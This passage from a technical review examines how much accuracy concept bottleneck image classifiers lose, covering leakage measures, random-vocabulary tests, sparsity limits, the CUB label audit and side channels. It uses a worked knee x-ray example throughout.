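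To recover some of this, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Here, the final layer of the concept model learns from the probe. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the layer's error on the correct labels, a penalty that keeps its weights sparse, and a measure of how far its class scores are from the probe's. The probe's scores contain information that the labels lack, such as that a photographed lemon looks a lot like an orange and nothing like a truck. The concept model's class scores still come from the concept scores alone, so distillation adds no side channel.

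On ImageNet100, distillation raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, which closed about a third of the gap with the probe and left 5.8 points. On Places365, where the probe reached 47.33%, distillation raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, which closed only about an eighth of the gap and left 11.9 points.

### What the gap depends on

For the figures above, a vision-language model called SAIL scored the concepts. When Tapli and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 backbone and changed only the scorer, the distilled model's accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 85.5% with SAIL, 87.00% with FLAIR, 89.16% with CLIP and 90.12% with SigLIP. With SigLIP the gap is about 1.2 points, a fifth of what it is with SAIL.

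Some of the accuracy recovered with SigLIP may come from information that isn't about the concepts, rather than from better recognition of them. Tapli and colleagues measured how concentrated each scorer's responses are using entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate and high when many get similar responses. On ImageNet100, SAIL's entropy was 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts and 4.50 for a list of terms from Roman law. SigLIP's was 4.49 and 4.53, so by this measure its responses to a relevant vocabulary and an irrelevant one hardly differ. Tapli and colleagues want distilled models tested further for leakage.

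The choice of vocabulary matters most when the concepts don't cover the task. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3's concepts with ones from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Accuracy fell by no more than about 1.5 points on four of their datasets, but on CUB it fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on bird species such as the groove-billed ani.

Skirzyński and colleagues isolated this effect with generated pictures of cartoon robots, whose type is set by a known rule about their body parts. An unconstrained network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model reached 84.5% when given the seven concepts in the rule. It reached 77.6% with the concepts an annotator would list from a limited sample, which missed some of the foot shapes in the test set. When CLIP labelled the pictures with those same concepts, accuracy was 71.9%,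 but this run also switched to the label-free method, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. Concepts chosen by a language model gave 72.7%. The gap from the unconstrained network ranged from 3.5 to about 16 points on the same pictures. Real tasks are messier, so the order of these results is more useful than their size.

On some tasks the bottleneck model does much better. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models check images of completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks that must contain every digit. Each model could pass boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of those it decided itself. The concept bottleneck model decided 79.8% of the boards and the unconstrained network 2.6%. Whether a board is valid follows exactly from the concepts, and there were only 1,000 boards, so the unconstrained network had few examples from which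 to learn the rules of Sudoku.

### How a weak baseline hides the cost

Oikarinen and colleagues compared their concept model with the ordinary network and with a version of that network that had the same limit of 25 to 35 weights per class as the concept model. They also trained a dense concept model without that limit.

| Accuracy | Places365 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 48.56% | 76.13% | 76.70% |
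| Sparse ordinary network | 38.46% | 74.35% | 75.96% |
| Label-free concept model, sparse | 43.68% | 71.95% | 74.31% |
| Label-free concept model, dense | 48.25% | 74.09% | 74.25% |

On Places365, the concept model is 5.2 points more accurate than the sparse network and 4.9 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Oikarinen and colleagues compare it with the sparse network and conclude that the concept bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. That comparison only shows how the concepts affect accuracy for somebody who has already decided to use few weights. But there is no reason to limit an ordinary network to few weights, because its features have no names and few people would want to read its weights.

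On Places365, the dense model, which removes the limit, recovers 4.6 of the 4.9 points of accuracy lost, so nearly all of the measured loss there comes from keeping the rule short. On ImageNet, the limit accounts for about half of the gap. The dense model avoids this loss, but its explanations are too long for a person to follow. Its explanation for a photograph of a poodle ends with the combined effect of 4,512 further concepts. If the purpose is a decision that a person can follow, the total loss should include the accuracy lost to sparsity.

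A baseline can also be weak because it was poorly trained or uses poor features. Koh's joint model got 80.1% of the birds right, 2.4 points less than its own baseline. It would appear to gain 2.7 points if compared with the 77.4% baseline that Almudévar and colleagues used for the same birds. *AnyBottle* (2026) compared several concept methods with a black-box network on six datasets and found that the differences narrowed for every method on the one dataset where the black-box network was weak.

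A linear probe is also a restricted baseline, because its backbone stays fixed. It isolates the performance lost by adding concepts to a given set of features, but somebody choosing a system could also retrain the backbone or pick a better one. Comparisons between concept methods must at least use the same backbone. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) gives every method the same feature extractor and reports a linear probe on it for reference.

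Tapli and colleagues report 54.64% accuracy on Places365 for CBM-Suite, against 43.68% for the earlier label-free model, but CBM-Suite used a newer and stronger backbone than the label-free model's ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, their distilled model scored 35.44%.

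## Checking whether the accuracy really comes from the concepts

In the clinic with four equally common kinds of knee, a model that knows only whether there is a spur can be right 50% of the time. Now suppose that a concept bottleneck model has "spur" as its only concept and still gets every knee right. Its scores look like this:

| Knee | Spur score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| No signs | 0.01 | 0 |
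| Narrowed joint only | 0.09 | 0 |
| Spur only | 0.91 | 1 |
| Both | 0.99 | 1 |

All four scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%, and a radiologist would conclude that the model is very good at finding spurs. But the final layer can also distinguish 0.91 from 0.99 and use that difference to detect whether the joint is narrowed, which is called leakage. If an engineer rounds the scores before they reach the final layer, this extra information is lost and accuracy falls back to 50%. Without the rounding, the accuracy gap with a perfect unconstrained network is zero, even though the concept accounts for only half of the accuracy.

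Joint training favours scores like these. The usual penalty for a yes/no concept is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model correctly scored every knee at 0.01 or 0.99, this penalty would average 0.010. Moving half of the knees to 0.09 or 0.91 raises the average to 0.052. But the penalty on the answer can then fall from 0.69, its value when the model gives two classes equal probability, to almost zero. The total penalty therefore falls unless the weight λ on the concept penalty exceeds about 16. Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which requires a score to contain everything about its concept but doesn't exclude other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole x-ray and still meet the requirement.

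Leakage also means that correcting a concept can make the model's answer worse. In models that use raw scores, researchers usually overwrite a concept with the 5th or 95th percentile of its past scores, which here are 0.01 and 0.99. A radiologist who confirms the spur in a spur-only knee therefore moves the score from 0.91 to 0.99, and the model changes its answer to "both". If she enters the correct value for every knee, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. True concept values also made grades slightly worse in the knee models that Koh and colleagues trained with λ = 0.01.

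### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish information that a score carries about the answer from information that it carries about other concepts. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the model's score, y for the answer, and H for entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity measured in bits. Concept–task leakage is

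CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the clinic, H(y) is 2 bits. The true spur label provides 1 of them and the leaky score provides both, so the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If a score is less informative about the answer than the true label, the model has learned the concept poorly, so the formula gives zero.

Interconcept leakage compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do:

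ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the clinic adds "narrowed joint" to the vocabulary, and the model scores it correctly as 0 or 1. The two true concepts are independent, so the second term is zero. But the spur score still contains the full bit about narrowing, which gives 1/√(2 × 1), or about 0.71. That bit no longer raises accuracy, because the final layer can now get it from the narrowing score. Parisini and colleagues suggest that such duplication can still help as a backup when a model predicts concepts poorly.

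Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage for all the concepts together, as what the scores add about the answer once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

With "spur" alone, this measure is 1 bit. After the clinic adds "narrowed joint", it is zero, because the two true concepts already determine the class. But the spur score hasn't changed, and correcting it could still disturb the answer. A result of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that each score represents only the concept it is named after. To estimate the measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. They tested this mainly on synthetic data, where some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

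Parisini and colleagues show why concept accuracy isn't enough. They trained two models on artificial images of three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, one model did as well as a rule trained on the true concepts, while the other was 67 points less accurate than such a rule. The leakage scores had distinguished the two models before any concepts were replaced. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between concept–task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49, on images of skin lesions, to 0.84. It was 0.72 on CUB, the bird photographs.

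In the same experiments, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when they made the answer depend on the concepts in a way that a linear final layer could not represent. Missing concepts and an overly simple final layer are two common causes of an accuracy gap. In a model that is free to leak, they can cause leakage instead, so the measured gap stays small and can understate the effect of the constraint. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

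### Replacing the concepts with nonsense

These measures need true concept labels, which most large datasets lack. A cruder test that doesn't need them is to replace the vocabulary with nonsense, keep the method the same, and see whether accuracy falls.

Tapli and colleagues gave linear concept bottleneck models two irrelevant vocabularies for classifying ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One was 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and the other was words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate". Accuracy stayed above 85% with either, compared with about 88% for a linear model with relevant concepts.

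In these models, as in the label-free method, two linear maps in a row amount to one. Let z be the list of features that the backbone produces for a photograph. A linear concept predictor multiplies it by a table of weights W_c to get the concept scores, and the final layer multiplies those scores by another table W_f to get the class scores. The result is

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z

where W is a single table of weights, as in a linear probe. Suppose there are two features, a and b, and the two concept scores are a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b. The final layer can therefore reproduce any linear rule on the original features, and it makes no difference whether the scores are called "spur" and "narrowing" or "fifth" and "handle".

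With fewer concepts than features, some information has to go. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, work out how much when the concept layer is entirely random. Let there be k concepts and d features, let w be the weights of any linear rule on the features, and let v be the largest variance of the features in any direction. The best imitation of that rule through the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

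v (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so the 2,500 random strings were enough, in principle, to preserve everything a linear probe could use. The 4,505 concepts in the label-free model of ImageNet were also enough.

A model's accuracy is not evidence that it uses real concepts sensibly if a nonsense list, such as Roman legal terms, would have made it nearly as accurate. The model might still use real concepts sensibly. For example, its score for "bright orange color" may well rise for orange things.

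Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept predictor. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, from about 85.5% to about 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. They didn't test the Roman law terms with this step, so it isn't known how those would have done.

The accuracy that remains with nonsense concepts is less surprising given that the non-linear step sits between two linear maps inside the concept predictor, so the second map and the final layer can still be multiplied into one. The vocabulary now matters because it shapes the features that these two maps work on. Random strings shape them too, since the vision-language model turns every string into numbers and scores each photograph against it. A model should therefore at least lose accuracy when its concepts are replaced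 with nonsense, and the accuracy it keeps needs a separate explanation.

### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

If random concepts work because there are so many of them, the obvious response is to allow only a few. Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure for this, the number of effective concepts, or NEC. It is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. For C classes and k concepts,

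NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[(W_f)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

where the bracket counts 1 for every nonzero weight. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, on the grounds that a person can easily check five concepts.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, also gets its concept labels differently. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class, then an object detector looks for them in the training photographs and draws a box around each one it finds. VLG-CBM drops concepts the detector never finds, such as "loud music", which the label-free method had allowed into its vocabulary for photographs. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 for a random concept layer, the label-free method and VLG-CBM.

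| Dataset and backbone | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In most rows the random layer does much worse than the others, so the limit usually works as intended. It also changes the estimated accuracy loss. On ImageNet, the label-free model was about 4 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 network when it could use 25 to 35 concepts per class, but it is almost 16 points below with five. VLG-CBM is only 3 points below with five, so a model can give short explanations without losing much accuracy.

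The last row is an exception. With five random scores per class, the model names the bird correctly 68.91% of the time, well above the label-free model's result. This is probably because the backbone had already been trained on the same 200 species. If its features separate the species cleanly, even a few random mixtures of those features are informative. Whether a low NEC rules out random concepts therefore depends on the backbone, so any result at low NEC should be reported with a random baseline.

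Showing a reader the five largest contributions doesn't replace limiting the number of concepts a model uses, because the smaller contributions can also change the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB and deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of those of LaBo, the other method that uses concepts written by GPT-3. It changed 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use about five concepts.

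A low NEC also doesn't rule out the leak in the clinic, where a single spur score encodes all four classes, because that model uses only one concept per class. The concept labels can also contain information about the class before training starts. For each photograph, the detector behind VLG-CBM looks only for the concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class. If "orange beak" is on the list for one species and not for another, every photograph of the second species gets the label "absent", even if the beak is orange. A model can then lower its concept error by recognising the species first.

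### Predicting the species from true concept labels

The most direct check is to train a classifier on the true concept labels alone, without the images, and measure its accuracy. In the clinic, a classifier can reach 50% accuracy from the true spur labels, so a bottleneck that reaches 100% must be getting the other 50 percentage points from information beyond those labels.

In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify birds from the usual 112 concepts, using the original labels that one worker gave each photograph. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and a collection of decision trees. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Published accuracies for concept bottleneck models are commonly above 70%.

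The published models mostly learn from class-level labels. Those labels were unsuitable for the audit's test because each species has a unique list of them, so a classifier could simply look up the species from its list.

The 82% agreement between class-level and per-image labels rose to 84% when the researchers kept only the labels that the worker was most certain of, so careless labelling isn't the main explanation for the mismatch. The relevant part of the bird is often hidden, and the majority vote within a species erases differences between males and females. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw the concept but the class-level label marks it as absent.

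A model that reported exactly what the worker saw would therefore score about 82% concept accuracy against class-level labels. The models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on these labels reached about 95%, which is possible only by predicting a species' typical features even when the photograph doesn't show them. Near-perfect concept accuracy on CUB is a sign that the model recognises species, though most readers would take it to mean that the model detects the concepts in each photograph.

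### Information that bypasses the scores

In the audit, the researchers then checked whether the extra accuracy comes from the concept scores. For each trained model, they fitted a new linear classifier to the concept scores and compared its accuracy with the model's. They call the difference the bypass gap. They tested a jointly trained concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which gives each concept both a score and a list of numbers and predicts the answer from the lists.

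| Labels and model | Own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, bottleneck | 72.64% | 69.03% | 68.45% | 3.61 |
| Class-level, embedding | 76.91% | 69.68% | 69.54% | 7.23 |
| Per-image, bottleneck | 58.20% | 57.16% | 52.06% | 1.04 |
| Per-image, embedding | 67.52% | 52.21% | 38.76% | 15.31 |

For the embedding model, 7 to 15 points of accuracy can't be recovered from the scores users see. A classifier fitted to the internal lists recovered about three quarters of those points with class-level labels and all of them with per-image labels, so most of the missing information is in the lists. The bottleneck's gaps are smaller and may arise only because its own final layer was trained together with the rest of the network and the new classifier was not.

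On CUB, rounding removes almost none of the surplus from models trained on class-level labels, though it removed all of it in the clinic. The clinic had one concept, which rounding reduced to one bit, but CUB has 112, and eight yes/no scores are enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. Makonnen and colleagues note that earlier research also found leakage through yes/no concepts, though less of it. With per-image labels, rounding does lower accuracy. The embedding model's rounded scores support 38.76% accuracy, close to what the true labels support, while the bottleneck's still support 52%.

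### What the bird scores respond to

Even if a model's prediction depends only on its concept scores, a score called "curved beak" may respond to something other than the beak. To find out how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues trained concept predictors that differed in how much of the photograph they could use for each feature. An ordinary ResNet-50 can use most or all of it, while a BagNet computes each feature from a small square patch. They trained all the predictors on class-level concept labels only, froze them, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

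| Backbone | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 16% |

Going from the whole photograph to 33-pixel patches lowers concept accuracy by only 5 points but species accuracy by 29. Most of the lost species information was apparently not needed to predict the concepts. Some of it may have been legitimate, because a patch that covers about 2% of the picture is too small to show a bird's shape or wing pattern. Changing the backbone may also alter more than patch size, so the researchers don't treat the 29 points as an exact measurement.

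With per-image labels, the 33-pixel model's scores supported 25% species accuracy. The true labels support 37.5%, which is between this result and the 43% result. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The clinic's arithmetic predicts this trade-off between concepts and answers.

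The overall size of the features also carried species information. A concept score is usually the product of the features and a set of weights, so it rises when the features match the concept, but also when they are large. In a standard concept bottleneck model, size accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Removing its influence reduced concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Part of that drop in species accuracy could be a training problem, since the scores then vary over a much narrower range.

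Patches are useful here because researchers can trace each score to one place in the photograph. With class-level labels, the strongest response for head and bill concepts was near the right part 80% of the time, compared with 18% for body concepts, 3% for legs and 1% for tails. The model mostly responded to the head, which is a good guide to the species. Because these labels give every bird of a species the same list of concepts, the head is also a good guide to every concept on that list. With per-image labels, accuracy in locating the right part rose to 46% for body concepts and fell to 59% for head and bill concepts. It stayed below 10% for tails and legs, perhaps because they are small.

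Blurring parts of the image gives a similar test for models that can't be traced in this way. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it about half as much. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though someone watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

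### How far published gaps understate the cost

Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model was 2.4 points less accurate on CUB than the standard network, which scored 82.5%. If a model that used the concepts strictly could reach only 37.5%, the gap would be 45 points.

The larger figure doesn't measure the cost either. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference value rather than an upper bound, because each photograph's labels come from a single worker and contain mistakes. The labels are also yes/no answers, while a model can detect from the photograph how curved a beak is or how red a belly is, and may use this without departing from the concept. Better labels would probably raise the reference value, but the audit can't show by how much. It does show that the 2.4-point gap can't be taken as the cost of using the concepts strictly, because a model can reach such accuracy on CUB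 with information that the concepts don't contain. The researchers accept that some of this information may be harmless where the vocabulary is incomplete, but they want its source identified before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts.

Leakage is also unusually easy on CUB, which has 112 concepts, labels that identify the species, and photographs with a lot of detail that the concepts don't cover. The audit covers no other dataset. A knee model with ten concepts that radiologists themselves use for grading has fewer scores that could carry extra information, and grading requires less of it, so the model's small accuracy gap may be less distorted by leakage. Researchers could check this with the same test used on CUB, by training a classifier on the radiologists' own concept labels and seeing whether it grades knees as well as the bottleneck does.

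## Recovering lost accuracy and what each method gives up

Suppose the clinic's only concept is "spur", so a strict concept bottleneck model gets half of the knees right. To recover the other half, an engineer can add "narrowed joint" to the vocabulary. That keeps the model readable, but somebody has to think of the concept and label the knees for it. She can instead let information about narrowing reach the answer without passing through a named concept. This needs no new labels, but the concept scores no longer account for the whole answer.

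### A larger or better-chosen vocabulary

In Skirzyński and colleagues' cartoon-robot test, models using the concepts that determined a robot's type were about 7 points more accurate than models using an annotator's list. On real data nobody knows the right list, so engineers tend to add many concepts, which gives anyone checking a decision more to read.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the list in order so that people can stop early. Their procedure picks one concept c at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

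I(c; y) − (average of I(c; s) over the concepts s already chosen)

The term I(c; y) favours concepts that predict the answer y, and the average penalises concepts that repeat those already chosen. Once "has red breast" is on a list for birds, "has red chest" adds almost nothing, so the next pick might be beak shape. One model is then trained to predict from the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on.

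*AnyBottle* gives an idea of how much it helps to select carefully from a large pool of unnamed features. Averaged over six image datasets, its method used 145 features and ended 0.4 accuracy points below the unconstrained network, while random selection used 231 and ended 2.1 points below.

### Concepts discovered in a trained network

That pool comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a backbone's features a as another list h, usually a longer one, and then rebuilds the features from h. Training minimises

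‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where â is the rebuilt version and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h. The penalty on that sum keeps most entries at zero for any one image. Many entries end up responding to something a person would recognise, which makes them candidate concepts.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, turn these entries into a model called M-CBM. For each entry, they give ten images that activate it and ten that don't to GPT-4.1, a language model that can also process images, and ask it for a name. GPT-4.1 then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images. They include this labelling step because they consider a name "only a hypothesis" about what an entry responds to. They train a new concept layer on the labels, and a final layer with few nonzero weights predicts the class. Naming and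 labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

They compare methods at about five contributing concepts per decision, meaning that, on average, five concepts make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Label-free model | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.67% | 58.08% | 73.70% |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.37% | 61.44% | 72.75% |
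| ImageNet | 76.15% | 62.20% | 72.18% |

M-CBM recovers most of the accuracy that the label-free method loses, but gaps of 3 to 7 points remain. Concepts taken from the network itself have the advantage of being present in the images. Language models prompted for skin lesion concepts often produced ones like "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show.

De Santis and colleagues left out of this comparison the original VLG-CBM, which had seemed to give short explanations while losing only about 3 points on ImageNet. They found that on CUB it matched the ordinary network with one or two concepts per decision even when the concepts were random words, because its labels depend on each photograph's class. With labels that ignore the class, it scored 69.12% at five concepts. M-CBM has a milder form of the same problem, since random words do about as well as its real concepts on CUB with ten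 or more concepts per decision.

*AnyBottle* starts from a teacher, an unconstrained classifier trained on the same fixed backbone. In each round, the method finds the images where the concept model differs most from the teacher, locates the regions that the teacher uses but the current concepts miss, and adds the autoencoder entry that best explains the remaining difference. One round added an entry for toothed chains, which improved chainsaw recognition.

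The finished model matches its teacher on four of the six image datasets and comes within two points on the other two, dog breeds and skin lesions. With about 100 entries, it comes within 0.2 points of a trained teacher on two text datasets. These are very good results, but five of the six image datasets have twenty classes or fewer. The comparison also leaves out any accuracy the teacher would gain from retraining the backbone.

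### Whether discovered concepts count as a human vocabulary

*AnyBottle* selects its features before naming them. Its 0.4-point gap is therefore the accuracy lost by using a small set of sparse features, and would be the same if nobody could name them. M-CBM comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost by using human concepts, because its concept layer learns from labels that depend partly on the names. This may be one reason its gaps are larger, though the two methods also use different backbones and allow different numbers of concepts.

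The names can be wrong. M-CBM's vocabulary for moles included terms for skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole misled GPT-4.1. An accurately named concept can still be a bad reason for a diagnosis. If a teacher diagnoses collapsed lungs from chest drains, an entry for chest drains would be selected. *AnyBottle* accepts this and argues that a person could spot such an entry more easily in a short list.

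De Santis and colleagues see new concepts as a chance to learn from machines, and cite researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Limiting a human vocabulary to words people already use would rule out such concepts. The chess example suggests that a reasonable test is whether people who have seen some examples of a discovered concept can recognise it in new images and agree with the model about where it is present. M-CBM's scores ranked bird photographs with a concept above those without it about 90% of the time, but the labels came from GPT-4.1. The result therefore shows that a network can learn GPT-4.1's labels, but not whether a person would apply the concept names in the same way.

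### A vector for each concept

In a concept embedding model, the network computes from the image a score pᵢ for concept i and two lists of numbers, vᵢ⁺ for "present" and vᵢ⁻ for "absent". The final layer receives the mixture

vᵢ = pᵢvᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)vᵢ⁻

In the clinic, the two lists for "spur" could be (1, n) and (0, n), where n is 1 if the joint is narrowed and 0 otherwise. The model can then name all four classes from one concept, but a radiologist who reads only the spur score cannot see n.

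Galliamov and colleagues report 75.9% accuracy on CUB for a version of this model, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck. The version's leakage score was also almost twice as high (8.74 compared with 4.69). In an audit on the same bird dataset, Saralajew and colleagues could not recover up to 15 points of an embedding model's accuracy from its scores.

Correcting the spur score from 0 to 1 replaces (0, n) with (1, n), which keeps the information about narrowing. This works only if training has made both lists useful. When the score is near 0, the "present" list has almost no effect on the answer, so training barely shapes it for that x-ray. Developers therefore replace some randomly chosen scores with their true values during training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows that embedding models trained without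 this step can stop responding to corrections when the vocabulary is incomplete.

### Side channels and how to measure reliance on them

A side channel gives the final layer some unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores. One extra number for narrowing would bring the clinic's model back to 100% accuracy. But training could put the whole answer into the side channel, and then the spur score would have no effect.

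Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by running the model twice on each image. The first run is normal. In the other, they replace the side channel's output with its distribution over the training images, so that it carries nothing about the image at hand. If yᵢ and ȳᵢ are the two predictions for image i, the Sidechannel Independence Score over n images is

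SIS = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = ȳᵢ]

the share of predictions that stay the same. In the clinic, the model without its side channel can only separate knees with a spur from knees without one, so half of its answers change and the score is 50%. With 1,000 test images, the error bound that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of about 4.3 points either way at 95% confidence.

They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. They then added a training penalty on the difference between the two runs' predictions. For a model with a linear final layer that judged from photographs whether celebrities were young, the best accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The largest weights also moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as gray hair. The improvement came with little loss of accuracy, although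 the penalised model may still use its side channel to some extent.

Reducing a model's reliance on a side channel is harder when the final layer is simple. The clinic's second-opinion task requires separating knees with exactly one of the two signs from all the others, which no weighted sum of the two concepts can do. A side channel can supply "spur without narrowing" as a number, so a linear model will use it even though the vocabulary is complete. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, Debot and Marra's linear models were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Using a neural network as the final layer avoided this tradeoff, but people can't read the network's rule.

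The score is also reliable only if the concept scores themselves don't leak. A penalty that closes the side channel could push the same information into the concept scores, so a high score should come with the leakage tests described earlier.

### Penalising surplus information

Engineers can also try to regain accuracy while making the scores cleaner. Galliamov and colleagues train models to maximise

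I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − βI(X;C)

where Z is the backbone's features and β sets the penalty on information that the concepts C carry about the image X. On CUB, one version of the penalty raised a jointly trained bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered its leakage score from 4.69 to 2.01. Readability improves here, but the unconstrained network scored 91.9%, so the penalty closed less than a tenth of the gap. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, it closed about three quarters of a 7-point gap. On the animal photographs of AwA2, some models lost about a point.

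It isn't clear why the penalty helps. Galliamov and colleagues found that their ordinary bottlenecks carried less information about the image than the penalised ones, the reverse of what the formula should produce. They suggest that ordinary bottlenecks lose useful information as well as irrelevant information.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real vocabularies are usually incomplete, which prevents a strict model from being accurate. In Espinosa Zarlenga's test with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts in CUB, a strict bottleneck scored 47.6%. A hybrid with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers scored 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well.

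In this argument, leakage is benign under two conditions. First, R, the extra information, must supply what the concepts lack about the answer, so that I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Second, the model's information about each concept must be in the part that a correction overwrites, separate from R. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error on the answer when every concept is set to its true value and R is unchanged. There is a proof of the first condition under idealised assumptions, but the only support for the second is the hypothesis that networks tend towards simple solutions.

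The standard objection to leaky scores is that correcting one changes something other than the named concept. When the clinic's radiologist confirmed a spur, the model wrongly added a narrowed joint. Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments showed a similar problem. With 9 of AwA2's 85 concepts, models that kept the extra information inside their scores were more accurate than the strict bottleneck before any corrections, but lost accuracy as corrections began. The hybrid avoids this because corrections don't change its 500 unnamed numbers.

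That is a good answer about correcting the model but a weaker one about understanding its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. Yet a strict model's answer follows entirely from its scores, even when that answer is wrong. With the hybrid, a reader can't tell from the scores what produced the extra 26 points.

Espinosa Zarlenga also reports that the hybrid and the strict model shared an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species, about as many as two strict models share. But this comparison ignores the smaller weights, and Srivastava and colleagues showed that deleting those can change many predictions. The hybrid is clearly better for a radiologist who wants to add her own knowledge, but its unnamed numbers are a serious problem for an inspector checking whether the model relies on chest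 drains, since a drain could influence the diagnosis through them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts matter but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

### What corrections are worth

The benefit of corrections has to be weighed against the accuracy gap. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, the joint bottleneck had lost no measurable accuracy before any corrections, and correcting two concepts cut the typical error by about a quarter. On this task, the benefit is therefore much larger than the loss, provided a radiologist is available to make the corrections and gets them right.

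Her time matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept model makes 30 more mistakes than an ordinary network on 1,000 x-rays, and that she fixes 40 by checking the concepts on 100 of those x-rays. The hospital ends up with 10 fewer mistakes than if it had used the ordinary network alone. But she could have spent that time grading the same 100 knees herself and overruling the ordinary network. The concepts are worth having if checking a few of them is faster or more reliable than grading the whole knee.

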